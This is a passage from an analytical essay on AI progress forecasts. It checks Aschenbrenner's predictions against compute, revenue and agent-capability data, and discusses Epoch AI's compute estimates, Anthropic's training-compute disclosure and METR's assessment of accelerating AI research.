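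The objection weakens the reason for expecting AGI after 5 more OOMs. It doesn't affect his test for AGI, because people can see whether an AI does a researcher's job without measuring its ability on a scale.

### The shortage of text

Aschenbrenner thought a shortage of training text could stall progress. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, an archive of the web, held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but the research he cites found that the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes.

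His answer was that models learn inefficiently from text. A model in training skims a maths textbook once, while a student stops to think, discusses it with friends and retries the exercises until they make sense. Training that imitated the student might get much more from the same text. He also pointed to AlphaGo, a program that learned Go first from human games and then by playing millions of games against itself, and went on to beat the world's best players.

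In 2024 this was largely conjecture because companies kept their results secret, but it has been right so far. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) finds that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software have all kept working.

### The first year's record

A June 2025 audit of the essay's numbers roughly supported Aschenbrenner's estimate that each driver grows by half an OOM a year. His trend implied training runs of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above the trend for its date, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to half an OOM below it.

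The audit's case on algorithms is weaker than it looks. It combined published savings from better training methods, network designs and data into a gain of 3.5-fold to 10-fold, or 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year over 15 months. But the audit checked compute over the full 27 months since GPT-4's release, and over that period the same savings come to only 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year. Developers also adopt few of the methods that promise large savings, so the true gain could be smaller still.

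The audit estimated gains from unhobbling at 0.56 OOM a year (range 0.2 to 0.9) and compared this with a forecast of 0.5. The essay contains no such forecast, and the audit's estimate is a rough conversion from benchmark scores.

Investment was on schedule, with four large technology companies planning to spend about $320 billion in 2025, although not all of it on AI. The largest clusters were behind schedule. The trend implied a cluster equivalent to 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the largest confirmed training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000. Revenue was several months behind schedule.

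GPT-5, released in August 2025, was also below the compute trend, which implied an increase of about 1.2 OOMs over GPT-4 by then. A good part of GPT-5's improvement probably came from unhobbling, the driver Aschenbrenner left out of his total.

### Revenue

Revenue matters to the forecast because it pays for the next cluster. Aschenbrenner started from reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in six months, reaching $2 billion in February 2024. Extrapolating "very naively", he expected a single large technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, to earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026.

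No single company is known to have reached that by then. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated by comparison because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

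The miss came partly from rounding. Doubling $2 billion every six months gives $8 billion in February 2025, which Aschenbrenner rounded up to $10 billion. It gives $64 billion in August 2026, almost exactly what Anthropic was earning then, though he had extrapolated from OpenAI's figures.

Other forecasters underestimated revenue. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion only by the end of 2026. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company had $38 billion in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Aschenbrenner overestimated revenue, but by a smaller factor than *AI 2027* underestimated it.

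### The automated researcher

Aschenbrenner's main prediction runs to the end of 2027, when he expected an agent that could work independently on a problem for weeks, as a remote colleague would.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff show agents improving quickly on much shorter tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

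Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work in which its model Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to a measurement that relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Success also varies widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Yet in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher did not expect a result of that kind until about 2054. A system with this mix of strengths and weaknesses does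 not fit well on a single scale from preschooler to researcher.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement, which matters more for Aschenbrenner's test than the success rate on delegated tasks. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

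## Epoch AI's measurements and the limits of extrapolating compute

Aschenbrenner's count and the later corrections to Cotra's model both rely on Epoch AI for how fast training compute grows and methods improve. Most figures for recent models are estimates, because the leading companies no longer publish their training methods. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind its models.

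### Estimating a training run

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, Epoch AI can apply the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Otherwise it works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is often 30% to 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For GPT-4, leaked reports described about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 34% utilisation the training run would have used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵.

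*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) gathered training compute figures for 123 notable systems. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips were improving. Then deep learning took off and the doubling time fell to about six months, or a fourfold increase a year. A 2024 update from Epoch AI, with many more models, put growth since 2010 at four to five times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM, slightly faster than the half an OOM a year that Aschenbrenner assumed.

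### Whether the growth can last to 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade, to find which would stop this growth first.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
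| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Latency is the least familiar of these limits. A network's layers have to run in order, and the chips have to exchange results between steps, so each training step takes some minimum time no matter how many chips the developer adds. A large enough run would need more steps than fit into a few months.

Power is the tightest constraint. The researchers expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and more power if a developer spread one training run over several regions. Even so, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, roughly what fourfold yearly growth would produce. They concluded that the trend could physically continue to 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The individual estimates are loose, though, and the one for data ranges from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

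The trend is also harder to sustain if training runs grow faster than the supply of chips. If the largest training run grew 4.5-fold a year while the supply of new chips grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply would rise about tenfold in four years. A developer can sustain this for a while by moving chips from other work, but it also needs chips for research experiments and serving customers.

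### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it by comparing models of different dates and sizes. Suppose a 2023 model uses a ninth of the training compute that a 2021 model used to reach the same loss. Training methods have then become nine times as efficient in two years, which is a threefold gain each year.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a parameter or a token counts for more the later the model was trained. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The interval is wide partly because developers enlarged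 their models and improved their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) later estimated a rate of about sixfold a year, or 0.78 OOM, using benchmark scores instead of loss. It placed models and benchmarks on one scale, so that old and new models could be compared even if no single test suited both. Epoch AI's combined score, the ECI, uses the same approach. Part of the increase from 2.8-fold probably comes from the switch to benchmark scores, because they reflect gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning that a model's error on text does not.

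### Improvements that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption behind effective compute that better methods bring the same gain at every scale. Ho's results implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of under 100-fold.

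Most of the missing gain depended on scale. When the team extrapolated the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Much of the measured progress therefore came from using the Transformer, published in 2017, in ever larger training runs, and people who train small models have seen far less of it.

Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model in 2023, gives a partial reply in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He considers a future in which AI improves algorithms while the supply of hardware stays fixed. Scale-dependent methods would then bring smaller gains than the historical record suggests, and how much smaller depends on the length of the period measured.

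Davidson's example uses invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a small model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget. It finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, so the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. The correction reduces the gain by about a quarter, measured in OOMs, which Davidson considers a small effect.

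This works for a company that compares its methods every year or every few months, as Davidson guesses they do. It works less well for Ho's estimate, which spans 11 years in which compute grew by many OOMs. Forecasters who expect compute to keep growing can still use the historical rate, because that growth brings the scale-dependent gains with it. But if spending reaches a limit, as both Cotra and Aschenbrenner expected, algorithmic progress will probably slow too, and a forecast that treats the two as independent will leave out this slowdown.

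### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper and now work at Anthropic, gave outsiders an unusual chance to check these estimates. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). McCandlish added that people usually overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that many used far less than 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

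Growth of half an OOM a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 would bring training compute to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is almost a full OOM below that trend, or nearly two years behind it. Such a model used less than five times GPT-4's compute more than three years later, but some of the models in question still pushed the frontier forward.

"Most" allows exceptions, and the line is meant to track the largest runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10²⁶. But the figure he uses for Fable 5.0, 3 × 10²⁶, is only a third of the line's value for mid-2026. He had guessed the same figure for the Opus 4 models, and now thinks they used roughly a quarter of that. Anthropic seems to have expected faster growth. In early 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a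 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The disclosure changes the forecast dates less than one might expect, because forecasters can see how capable the models are. If the models used less compute than people thought, better methods must have contributed more, and total growth in effective compute can be the same. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 1 OOM a year, effective compute would grow by 3.25 OOMs between GPT-4 and mid-2026. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP gets only 0.7 of those from training compute, so the other 2.6 would have to come from methods, a gain of about sixfold a year. That happens to match the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, although the total of 1 OOM a year is an assumption.

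Forecasters started from compute because they could count it and because factories and power stations limit how fast it grows. If most of the trend comes from algorithms, there is less reason to trust the extrapolation, because the 2030 study puts a ceiling only on compute, the less important factor.

### Same loss, different abilities

Kaplan made the disclosure in a discussion of pretraining loss, a model's loss before reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and suggested that companies use loss to set common limits on development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not measure anything the model learns afterwards.

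oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss does not always mean a higher score, and the OpenAI models are the clearest example. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than either but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. A forecaster in 2024 who extrapolated loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scores higher. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the loss figures for Claude and GPT models are not comparable.

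Loss is still informative. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released, and the newest, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher score than Fable 5.2.

Pretraining loss has also stopped falling at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to Pachocki's data. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the change to a delay at OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, loss fell faster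 because delayed improvements arrived together, and the decline will slow again. This explanation is hard to rule out with less than a year of data after the break.

### A growth rate that changes

The calculation behind these forecasts divides by a constant rate, but capabilities have not improved at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

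In November 2026 METR reported a second acceleration, at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

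The main public evidence is the AECI trend. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With other developers' models included, the figure drops to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks this drop may be because Anthropic's own figures understated its earlier progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

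METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI doing research work accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Nostalgebraist, the blogger who complained about Moore's law, suggests a simpler cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page that predates METR's report by two years. The comment attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it began large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic began later. This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry, and METR's own view that other factors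 mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain METR's 80% for October 2026, but the evidence for that number is redacted.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) offers a third reading. dprkay redrew the AECI graph and found that it also fits a single jump when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The graph has so few models after October 2025 that it fits several explanations.

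### How much faster are the researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, assumes METR's result is correct and estimates how much research labour must have sped up to produce it. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better methods, and only the methods have sped up. To double the overall growth rate, methods must therefore improve more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If labour alone speeds up, it must rise by the square of the gain, which is 4-fold to 9-fold for her wider range of 2 to 3. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settles on roughly 10-fold. In informal polls,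 Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

Anthropic's later disclosure lowers this figure somewhat. If training compute contributed only 0.2 OOM of a yearly 1 OOM and methods contributed 0.8, then doubling the total while compute's contribution stays the same means raising that of methods to 1.8 OOM, a factor of 2.25. Squaring that factor gives about 5.

Cotra is more concerned that the acceleration could compound, with better models speeding up research that produces still better models. A naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. Even with milder compounding, dividing the remaining gap by the current rate would give the wrong date. A gap of 10 OOMs would take ten years to close at a steady 1 OOM a year, but less than three and a half if that rate doubled every year.

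Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80%. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute to run experiments. Researchers who can test more ideas need more chips to test them on, so a company whose staff become more productive has good reason to expand its research compute in step. Tadepalli borrows a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

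software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

The argument also undercuts Cotra's 10-fold figure. If research compute rose along with labour, a 2-fold to 3-fold gain in methods would at first need only 2 to 3 times as much of both. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for what the company used. Chips are scarce, so Anthropic might have been unable to add them that quickly.

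Whether METR's 80% is right also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI neither input would have grown as much, and the figure could be right. Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasting, because it implies that the supply of chips limits how far the acceleration can go.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two. He thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, and that a doubling of the pace without a shortage of compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still finds it plausible that compute for experiments will become the limit later, and he doubts that METR's result settles how much of algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs.
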